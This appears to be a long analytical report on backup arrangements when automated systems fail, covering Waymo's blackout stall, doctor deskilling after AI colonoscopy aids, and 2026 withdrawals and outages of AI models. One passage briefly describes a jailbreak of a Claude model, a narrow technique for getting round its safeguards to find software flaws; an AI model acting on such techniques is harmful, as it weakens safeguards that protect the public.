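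| Invented case | Cars moving | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cars, 10 agents, a request every 10 minutes | 200 | 600 |
| Twice as many agents | 400 | 400 |
| Half as many requests | 400 | 400 |
| Half as many cars | 200 | 200 |

The jam also forms quickly. If all 800 cars are moving when the lights go out, 300 will be standing still after seven minutes and 540 after 23. Jain told the hearing that Waymo can raise the number of agents as demand rises, but in this case the extra agents would have to start work within minutes.

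The real backlog built up more slowly than the one in the example because Waymo has more agents per car than the invented company, and its software often resolves a request before an agent responds. But the example leaves out cars that block one another, which Smith saw in pictures from the blackout. Agents may then have to free particular cars first, and a system that handles each car separately won't put them in the right order. Smith has also seen companies with poor methods for sorting and reassigning requests when there are too many, and he thinks this can make delays grow well beyond what the staff shortage alone would cause.

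Better software can make this problem worse. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen a great deal and that staffing will change accordingly. Suppose the invented fleet's normal requests fall by half and the company halves its team to five. If a dark junction is still as hard for the software, the next blackout will leave 100 cars moving instead of 200. There would be fewer agents for each car, though those who remain may be as skilled as ever, unlike Bainbridge's operators.

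### What more agents would have cost

Waymo hasn't published what remote assistance costs. At an assumed $25 an hour, keeping 70 people on duty around the clock would cost about $15 million a year, or 74 cents a ride at 400,000 rides a week. Doubling the team would add another 74 cents a ride, nearly all of it for idle staff, and half the fleet would still be stopped in the hypothetical blackout. A permanent reserve of agents is therefore a poor way to prepare for a rare event, and Waymo was reasonable not to keep one.

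Keeping people on call would be cheaper than employing extra permanent staff. Waymo says it has improved its staffing for major incidents since December, but Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, could not tell the supervisors how many people it had added. Participants at the hearing also discussed paying workers from delivery companies such as DoorDash to help with stalled cars on the spot.

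Cost is a much weaker excuse for the emergency hotline. SFCTA reports that Waymo also blamed the hotline's slow answers on the surge in requests from cars, so the same event that left cars in the road kept the fire department from getting through to have them moved. A few staff who answered only emergency services would have fixed that at little expense, since one or two people could have answered 31 calls in an evening. Cost doesn't explain the confirmation rule either. Waymo had written it for a small fleet and, by its own account, had not yet adapted it to the current one.

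### When to stop the service

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University and an expert on self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure", Fortune reported, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He did not think the cars' software had failed. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars started having problems.

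The hypothetical queue example supports his view. If the company had taken 600 of the 800 cars off the road at the start, nearly as many would have kept moving, so passengers would have lost very little, and few cars would have been stuck at junctions.

Waymo gave the hearing two reasons for waiting to suspend service. Cooper said its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips in progress and pause the service. That is a good reason to finish those trips, but it doesn't explain why the company didn't stop taking new bookings sooner. The second, better reason is that PG&E's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. A manager who expects power back within the hour may sensibly keep the service running. Suspending it also has drawbacks when trains aren't running normally, and cars that leave service have to cross dark junctions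 to reach a depot unless they can park nearby.

Still, Waymo could see how long its cars were waiting for answers, so it didn't need to predict when the blackout would end. It could have set a rule in advance, such as refusing new bookings once the average wait passed a minute. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, told Markey in its letter that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will put fewer taxis into service if necessary, which limits the primary system to what its fallback can handle.

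### Letting the cars decide more often

Waymo mainly chose to reduce the number of requests to its remote staff. It began sending all its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the hypothetical queue, halving the requests helps as much as doubling the staff, without the extra wages.

It would also help during a mobile network failure, when no number of agents could reach the cars. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) first suspected that this had happened in December. Waymo's later account points to overloaded staff instead, and outsiders don't have the data to check it. But an earthquake could easily knock out both the power and the network. Waymo says a car that loses contact can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over, but finding one may be difficult on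 a street full of stopped traffic.

The change carries a risk because the checks were there to catch mistakes, and a mistake at a junction can cause a collision. Every car in the fleet gets the same update, so software that misreads one kind of junction may do so all over the city. Waymo's best evidence is that its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals without incident. When something hasn't happened in *n* attempts, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its true rate at about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The collision rate could therefore be as high as one in about 2,300 crossings, or three collisions on another day like that one. Some of the 7,000 crossings also had a human check, so they are weaker evidence of how safely the cars cross without one.

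The human checks can also go wrong. According to American accident investigators, cited by Markey's office, one Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car wrong information. Fewer checks at dark junctions are probably the right choice, because waiting for them delayed an ambulance. Waymo could make a much stronger case for this by publishing how often an agent's answer changed what the car was going to do. If agents almost never changed the car's plan, the checks were adding delay and little safety. Markey asked all seven companies for this figure, and Waymo called it a trade secret.

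### Regulators and the stoppages of 2026

San Francisco cannot regulate Waymo, because California gives that power to two state agencies, the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Public Utilities Commission. Both looked into the blackout. At a commission conference on 9 January 2026, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A judge reprimanded the company for this. The figure of 1,593 comes from data it later submitted.

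A 2024 state law required driverless car companies, by 1 July 2026, to run a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. The dispatcher in December had waited more than 50 minutes. The law also lets first responders tell driverless cars to keep out of an emergency area. The phone rule covers only calls from people, so a car can still wait any length of time for a remote agent.

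There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported that Markey asked the national road safety agency to investigate the industry's use of remote assistance. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to that agency, wants the federal government to make companies keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also think a company should need another permit once its fleet passes a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

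Waymo expanded from six American cities in February 2026 to 15 in August, and its cars keep running into situations that they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). On 4 July gridlock in San Francisco trapped some of them, and batteries went flat (Clark (2026), in *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). In November several cars could not get through flooded streets there and caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused its service in the city (Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Both events were much smaller than the blackout, and neither is known to have overloaded the remote staff. But they show that an update for power cuts addresses only one thing that can stop many cars in one place. Waymo's response in November was also closer to what Koopman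 had recommended, because it paused service when only a few cars were stuck.

That same month California banned Waymo from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Waymo then stopped using interstate highways nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update, according to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. The recall concerned driving near closed freeway lanes and at junctions where a person directs traffic. Police directed traffic by hand during the December blackout, so a car that crosses dark junctions more decisively also has to recognise an officer telling it to stop.

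## Doctors working without AI after working with it: whether human skill survives as a backup

When the AI that helps a doctor fails, the backup is usually the same doctor, already in the room, so a hospital doesn't face Waymo's problem of having too few people for its cars. But a doctor who has come to rely on the software may perform worse without it than before the hospital bought it. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where researchers can count what doctors find with and without AI. One study found a clear drop in unaided performance within about three months, and two others found no such drop.

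### What the software does

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while pulling the tube out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

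The AI aid analyses the camera picture during the examination and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, meaning any growth on the lining. The doctor still steers the camera, judges whether the growth is real and removes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. Results in ordinary practice vary more. Zhou's unit at Stanford tried an aid for three months, saw no gain and didn't keep it. But *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, which found that an aid raised detection whatever the doctor's skill.

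### A fall from 28.4% to 22.4%

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, August 2025). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

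The centres introduced the aid between 25 November and 14 December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. From then on, the equipment switched the aid on or off according to the date, so doctors still did about half of their examinations without it. The researchers left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the aid arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The data run from 8 September 2021 to 9 March 2022:

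| Period | AI aid | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | none | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The number of advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to become cancer, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

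Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors came to rely on the aid and searched less attentively without it. They point to an earlier experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the aid was on. Romańczyk said the result had surprised him, Fortune (2025) reported. A commentary in the same journal called the study "the first real-world clinical evidence" of deskilling, according to Oncology News' *Routine AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*. Budzyń and colleagues were more cautious. Replying to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other doctors, they called the study "hypothesis-generating" and said that trials would have to show whether the effect was real.

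### What else changed that winter

The trial randomly assigned patients to have the aid or not, but only after the aid had arrived. The comparison between patients seen before and after its arrival was not randomized, so anything else that changed over the winter could explain the fall.

The workload rose from 795 examinations in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Poland had suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might change their habits. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting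 the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

The patients may have changed too. Those in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men. The researchers could adjust for that, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. Zhou thinks some differences probably remained after the adjustment. He also points out that the paper doesn't make clear whether the trial had randomised all the unaided patients in the second period.

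Some of the fall may be a return to normal after an unusually good autumn. The rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it started highest, at 39.7%, and by less than one point at the centre where it started lowest, at 21.7%.

A loss of unaided skill alone also doesn't easily explain the results of the aided examinations. With the aid on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% when they worked on their own in the autumn, although that difference could be due to chance. If doctors had become worse only at working alone, the aided rate should have been higher than 28.4%. Either something affecting all examinations had changed, such as the workload, or doctors were searching less carefully even with the aid on.

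Budzyń and colleagues also conclude that if using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, trials that compare aided and unaided examinations by the same doctors will exaggerate the benefit of the aid. In the Polish data the aid seems to add 2.9 points, but the unaided rate used for comparison had just fallen by six points. Zhou replies that one would first have to check whether the doctors in each trial's unaided group had been using AI.

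### Two studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without the aid, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori is also an author of the Polish study. The Norwegian team counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

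| Doctors | Before | With the aid | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the aid was removed, and the aid had not helped the experienced doctors. But the result doesn't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Counting only polyps of 5 mm or more could also hide a decline in finding smaller ones, which account for much of the aid's benefit.

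The second null result comes from *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a study of a centre in Japan that put the AI aid in half of its examination rooms from 2021 to 2023. Detection did not decline in the rooms without it. Over three years, though, doctors could have improved with experience, which could have offset a loss caused by AI.

Pedersen and colleagues offer one possible reason why their result differs from the Polish one: the Polish doctors were switching between aided and unaided days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using the aid altogether. A bad habit might show up on unaided days but fade within weeks once the aid was gone. The Polish arrangement is closer to a sudden one-day failure, and the Norwegian one to a supplier withdrawing its product. If this explanation is right, doctors perform worst at the start of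 a failure, and an average over the months after removal would hide this early drop.

None of this shows what happens to doctors who use the aid for every patient for ten years, or to those who trained with it from the start. In Poland, and probably in Japan, doctors were still doing about half their work without it.

Even if AI caused the whole fall in detection in Poland, the doctors there were a far better fallback than the manual typists at NATS, who could handle 7.5% of normal traffic. Without AI, the doctors found adenomas at 89% of the rate they achieved with it in the same months. Colonoscopy has the better fallback because the AI doesn't replace any staff.

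### Mammograms and diagnosis

In breast screening, AI replaces some of the radiologists' work. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. If a screening service cut its radiologists in proportion and then lost the AI, those who remained could do only about 56% of the reading, even if they had lost none of their skill.

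Of the nine studies that Sánchez appraised most closely, only the Polish one measured what doctors could do alone after a period of using AI. Several of the others concern automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong suggestions while using AI. In one, the readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI was wrong. In another, faulty advice misled doctors even after they had been trained about AI. The doctors in these studies may still have been able to work well without AI.

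In a trial of diagnosis from written cases, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4, a model from 2023, and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. Those doctors would have lost little if the AI had failed, because it raised their scores by only two points. A hospital that let such a model decide by itself would lose much more, because the model scored 18 points higher than doctors working without it.

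### A simulation in which failures preserve skill

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, used a mathematical model to ask what happens over a longer time. In the model, H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence. D is the share of work that people hand to the AI, and K is the AI's ability on the same scale as H. Skill changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

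The first half of the equation describes learning. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − D, and they learn very slowly when they have almost no skill. The small number ε lets them start learning again from zero. The second half describes forgetting, which is faster when people hand over more work. The constants α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting. In a second equation, people hand over more work when the AI is better than they are and when others are doing the same.

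Park and colleagues simulated this for 100 people over 200 steps. With K at 0.9 and an AI that never failed, average skill ended at 0.127. When outages forced everyone to work without the AI in 25% of the steps, average skill ended at 0.346.

These numbers describe simulated people, and they depend heavily on how fast people forget compared with how fast they learn. If D stays fixed and we ignore ε, skill eventually settles at

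H = 1 − βD / (α(1 − D))

With the study's baseline values, α = 0.05 and β = 0.03, people who do half of the work themselves keep a skill of 0.4, and those who hand over more than 62.5% of it end up with almost none. If they forget half as fast, doing half of the work keeps skill at 0.7, and they can hand over up to 77% before losing almost all their skill. Results varied similarly in Park and colleagues' own checks, where making the AI unavailable 20% of the time multiplied final skill by between 1.2 and 11, depending on the speed of forgetting and how many tasks the AI could do.

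For medicine, Park and colleagues took the forgetting rate from the Polish study, treating its 21% relative fall over 12 weeks as a loss of 2% a week. This assumes that AI caused the whole fall, which the study could not show. It also leaves out learning, although the doctors were still doing nearly half of their examinations without AI. Park and colleagues accept that the sudden collapse in their model is hypothetical and that nobody has yet observed one.

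Gaining the extra skill also lowers average quality in the model. Suppose the AI does all the work at a quality of 0.9 when it is available, and people do it at 0.346 in the other 25% of steps. Average quality is then 0.76 instead of 0.9, and the human backup is still only about a third as good as a fully competent person.

### What practice costs a hospital

The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that the aid adds less than a minute to an examination, so practising without it takes no extra staff time. But patients may have adenomas missed while doctors practise. If the aid were switched off for 1,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in about 80 fewer people based on the eight-point difference in the pooled trials, 29 fewer based on the Polish figures, and no fewer based on Stanford's. Many of these adenomas would be small and would never become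 cancer, and the aid also leads doctors to remove more harmless growths.

A hypothetical hospital does 5,000 colonoscopies a year, and its AI aid is unavailable for 1% of them, or 50 examinations. To keep its doctors in practice, the hospital switches the aid off for another 1,000 examinations, which prevents the entire six-point fall in adenoma detection seen in Poland. The practice lets doctors find adenomas in three more people during the failures, but it causes them to miss adenomas in 80 people on the practice days. At these rates, practising on patients only to prepare for short failures does much more harm than good.

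The answer changes if lost skill also affects examinations with the aid on, because the doctor still has to point the camera at the right places and notice what the software misses. If practice without the aid raised detection by two percentage points in the other 4,000 examinations, doctors would find adenomas in 80 more people, which would make up for those missed during practice. The low detection rate in aided examinations in Poland is consistent with such an effect but doesn't establish it. Whether a hospital should have doctors practise on patients depends much more on whether this effect exists than on how often the software fails.

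A hospital also has its own reasons to skip practice. Others judge its quality by its detection rate, and having doctors work some days without AI would lower that rate now to preserve skills the hospital may never need. Some of the benefit would also go to other hospitals when doctors change jobs.

Practice away from patients takes staff time instead. If ten doctors each gave up five colonoscopies a quarter to spend half a day on a simulator, the invented hospital would do 200 fewer colonoscopies a year, or 4% of its total.

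### The patient on the unaided day

The ethical objection to unaided practice is that it gives some patients a poorer examination so that later patients have a better-prepared doctor. The Polish trial's defence was that aided and unaided colonoscopy were both routine care, and the ethics committee did not require patients' consent. That view is still defensible, because the American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation on the aid in its 2025 guideline and no randomised trial has shown that the aid reduces cancers or deaths. But each large study like the one at the veterans' hospitals weakens it, and once the aid is standard care, switching it off for practice will mean withholding that care from patients.

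Hospitals could limit the harm by having doctors practise without the aid where it helps least. It did not help the experienced doctors in Norway, or those in the private practices studied in *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices*. Time of day may also matter. A conference abstract, *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, reports that at a Montreal hospital the aid was associated with a higher detection rate in a doctor's first three procedures of the day (49.9% against 39.4%), but from the fourth onwards the rate was about 40% with or without it. If other hospitals found the same, they could switch the aid off later in the day with little harm to patients.

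Rotating staff through rooms without the AI, much as the Japanese centre's layout would allow, keeps everyone in practice but doesn't reduce the number of patients examined without it. Keeping only a few doctors in practice would reduce that number, but only those few would be fully ready if the AI failed. Van de Sande and colleagues suggest simulators, which put no patient at risk, as an alternative to routine work without AI. Recorded video can test whether a doctor notices a polyp, but not whether the doctor would have steered the camera to it.

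The most promising remedy is for doctors to make their own judgement before seeing the AI's output. This is simple with a mammogram, because the radiologist can record a judgement first. In colonoscopy, a full second inspection would add several minutes, but the software could perhaps run silently and alert the doctor only when a polyp was about to leave the picture. Patients would keep most of the benefit of the AI, and doctors would practise their own skills in every examination. The hospital would also learn how often its doctors find polyps unaided, which van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to track separately from performance with AI.

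## AI models withdrawn or offline in 2026: what their customers could switch to

A doctor who loses an AI aid during a colonoscopy can still look at the screen. But many companies now give work to a large language model (software that reads and writes text) with nobody who could take over, so their usual fallback is another model. Two events in 2026 tested that fallback. In June, a US government order led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its two newest Claude models for almost three weeks, while its older ones kept running. In September, Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed on the same morning, and some older Claude models failed too.

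### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It was the company's first widely available "Mythos-class" model, a class especially strong at finding security flaws in software, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026). Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, to far fewer customers.

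At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US export control directive covering Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular leading AI model on national security grounds.

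The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It had heard only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all releases of leading models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

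David Sacks, who co-chairs the White House's council of science and technology advisers, defended the order. He wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that raised serious concerns, and that if Fable 5's safeguards failed, people who shouldn't have Mythos's abilities would get them. He added that Anthropic itself had called for Mythos to be regulated. Both accounts can be true, since a technique that has so far turned up only minor flaws might also work on serious ones. Outsiders can't judge how likely that is without seeing the jailbreak.

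On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of American organisations. Four days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 still needed an export licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

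The service customers got back was slightly different. The business site American Companies reported that Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the jailbreak in over 99% of tests, and that until 7 July subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Customers who used the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services still had no date for its return.

### What the older models could take over

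Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6, stayed online. Fable 5 normally passed questions on some sensitive topics to the older Opus 4.8, but requests were not redirected this way during the shutdown. *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*, an article on the developer site devtake, reports that programs requesting Fable 5 by name received "not found" errors. Customers had to change the model name in each program unless they had already set up their software to handle such an error.

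Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their routing rules, fallback settings and aliases for hidden links to the withdrawn models. An alias is a name that points to whichever model the supplier or customer chooses, often the newest, so a company using one could have moved to Fable 5 that week without anyone deciding to.

Customers who used Fable 5 for ordinary work, such as summarising letters, could probably return to their previous model easily. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most customers' instructions and tests must still have suited the older model. Security teams lost more. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and a former White House cyber official said many companies were using it to find flaws and test their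 defences. More than a hundred technology and security executives told the government that its order had "taken the best models away from defenders". Opus 4.8 could also answer security teams' questions, but it could not match the abilities they had wanted Mythos for.

Foreign customers also faced the risk that the US government would cut off their access. Alistair Carns, a British MP, wrote that hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model when "a foreign government" switched it off. Moving to another American company would not have removed that risk, because Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 was widely available when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5. In June, then, a customer using an older model from either company was less likely to lose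 access than one using the newest models from both.

### Three services fail on one morning

On Thursday 3 September the danger came from the other direction. These are the companies' own times and causes, in Pacific time:

| Service | Disruption | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 to 9:16 | An infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 6:30 to about 10:00 | An outage at a computing centre in Memphis |
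| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 7:43 to 8:17, with the incident open until 9:55 | A routing error |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the causes. OpenAI's 34-minute figure describes the routing error, but its status log, which Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) reproduces, shows an incident lasting almost two hours. "Elevated errors" means that some requests failed while others got through. Users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, but Google confirmed only a problem with newly created access keys, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

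Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. The value of a second model that morning depended heavily on which one a customer had chosen. Take a customer of Claude Opus 5, which was among the last Claude models to recover. The outage lasted 173 minutes. If we count any period of raised errors as a complete failure, the possible replacements would have covered these shares of it:

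| Replacement | Share of the 173 minutes |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | little or none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 30% or more |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | at least 87% |
| Grok | 4% |
| ChatGPT | 46% to 80% |

The figures for the older models come from a copy of Anthropic's log in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). At 6:50 Anthropic listed Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 among the failing models. By 8:25 Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.1 had recovered, and only Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 still had problems. Sonnet 5 was not on the list. IsDown's *Elevated errors for Claude Sonnet 5* (2026) records a separate fault in that model the same day, which lasted only 22 minutes. The ChatGPT figure is a range because its trouble may have ended with the routing error or lasted as long as Claude's.

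The model that had substituted for Fable 5 in June was useless in September, while a smaller model from the same company would have done better than either rival. Nobody could have predicted that ranking from a list of suppliers.

### Shared computers and moving customers

SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", meaning companies that rent its computers, but did not name them. Anthropic agreed in May to rent all the computing capacity of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. Claude and Grok also began to fail within seven minutes of each other, so a link between the two failures seems likely, although Anthropic has not confirmed one. SpaceXAI didn't explain what had gone wrong in Memphis, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute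 partners'* (2026).

Two AI services can share a site without sharing machines. SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic after having trouble making it work for Grok, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. The two services may have run in different buildings that relied on the same power or network. For a customer, this is much the same as sharing machines, and a contract with each company would not have revealed the shared dependence.

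There is no comparable evidence for ChatGPT. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime in their clouds, and Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, said it was operating normally. OpenAI blamed a routing error for ChatGPT's failure, which came 80 minutes after Claude's. Some users guessed that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. The timing is consistent with this, but the users offered no traffic figures.

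It is still reasonable to worry that an AI company could run short of capacity when a competitor's customers arrive, since it can run short when part of its own system fails. In another OpenAI outage, the company reported that a copy of a regional database became unavailable during maintenance and the remaining copies could not carry the full load. OpenAI had a different kind of failure on 23 July, when an infrastructure provider's network maintenance went wrong (OpenAI, 2026). After services began to recover, the provider's automatic defences against attacks disrupted them again, and the disruption lasted nearly seven hours in all.

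Forrester analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that businesses can't judge how concentrated their dependence is when suppliers don't explain overlapping failures. This is one argument for regulators to supervise dependence on a few suppliers.

### What customers did

Using several suppliers did not protect everyone in September. Cursor, a coding tool that offers models from several companies, had problems that it attributed to Grok and Claude. Duke University's record, Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), shows that Claude returned while OpenAI's services were still down. Duke's staff did not confirm that OpenAI's services were working again until 11:33 Pacific time, more than an hour and a half after OpenAI had closed its incident. University of Iowa ITS saw no direct effect on its campus users. It told them to use "alternative tools" for critical tasks if necessary, on a page that listed Claude, ChatGPT and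 Gemini as failing.

The most detailed account of an attempted switch is an anecdote. The day after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, a developer tried one of his own daily tasks on another supplier's model (Kondratiuk, in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*). He had assumed for months that he could change suppliers easily but had never tried. The task was to turn a software specification into a list of jobs, and two things went wrong:

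- His prompt, the written instructions for the model, produced vague and unstructured results. His usual model had been filling in details that he had never written down. Rewriting the prompt took about 20 minutes.
- One step relied on a tool call, in which the model asks another program for current data. The new model used a different format, so the call did nothing. The answer looked plausible but contained old data, and no error appeared.

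The second fault is much worse, because an operator who checks only whether the replacement gives an answer will overestimate its readiness. Kondratiuk found it because he was looking for problems. He now requires every fallback to log each step.

His test covered only one task, so it is weak evidence of how often switches fail. He also cites an IBM finding that 88% of enterprises lack a complete inventory of the AI they run. A company without such an inventory can't know that it has tested a switch for every service that needs one, though the finding doesn't measure how many companies have tested a switch.

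### An older model, a rival's model or no AI

An older model from the same supplier is usually the easiest replacement. The contract, login and data arrangements are already in place, and the format for tool calls is likely to be the same. The older model can remain available when a single new model is withdrawn, as in June. It won't help if the supplier closes, cuts off the customer or loses the computers that run both models.

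Another supplier's model protects against more of these events, provided that the two companies don't share a data centre or face the same government order, but it is harder to switch to. Johnny Yu of the research firm IDC said in ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?* that, as far as he knew, neither login credentials nor the state of a conversation could simply transfer to another model. A customer halfway through a complaint might have to start again. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a series of actions by itself, might leave a job unfinished, and its replacement would need a record of the steps already completed.

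The third kind of fallback uses no AI. A company might send enquiries to staff, return to an ordinary search page or offer only part of the service. Only this kind would have been unaffected by both the June order and the September outages, but a few clerks can't read as many letters as a model can. Yu thinks AI still mostly speeds up business software rather than forming its core. If so, switching to a fallback without AI would be easier than it sounds. It would be harder for a service built around a model from the start, which may have no older way of working to return to.

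### What it costs to keep a second model ready

Qualifying a model means confirming that it can do the work acceptably before anyone depends on it. The following example uses real tasks with invented figures. An insurer uses a model to read claim letters and wants to be able to switch to another supplier. A day of staff time costs the insurer $800.

The insurer's programmers first spend 40 days rewriting the prompts and tool calls. They then spend another 30 running past letters through the new model and having experienced staff check the answers. The insurer can't reuse its old results, because the two models will make different mistakes. Security and legal staff spend 25 days reviewing the new supplier. Greenberg Traurig lists what such a review may have to cover, including promises to customers, limits on where data can go, validation procedures and industry rules. The total is 95 days,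 at a cost of $76,000.

The insurer has to repeat part of this work whenever either model changes, which happens often. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and was running Fable 5.1 by 3 September. If the insurer's two suppliers make four important changes a year between them, and each change takes 15 days to check, upkeep costs $48,000 a year.

Reserved capacity is a separate purchase. Without it, the insurer pays the second supplier only for what it uses, but the supplier may not have room on a day when other companies are switching too. If a guaranteed share cost $10,000 a month, the insurer would pay $120,000 a year, two and a half times the cost of upkeep, for computers it hardly uses.

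Each day without a model costs the insurer $50,000. It expects twelve outages of three hours every year, which would cost $75,000, and one 18-day withdrawal every five years, which would cost an average of $180,000 a year. Its choices might look like this:

| Invented fallback | Outage losses prevented per year | Withdrawal losses prevented per year | Standing cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, same supplier | $15,000 | $162,000 | $10,000 |
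| Another supplier's model | $60,000 | $162,000 | $48,000 |
| Clerks reading letters | $15,000 | $36,000 | $60,000 |

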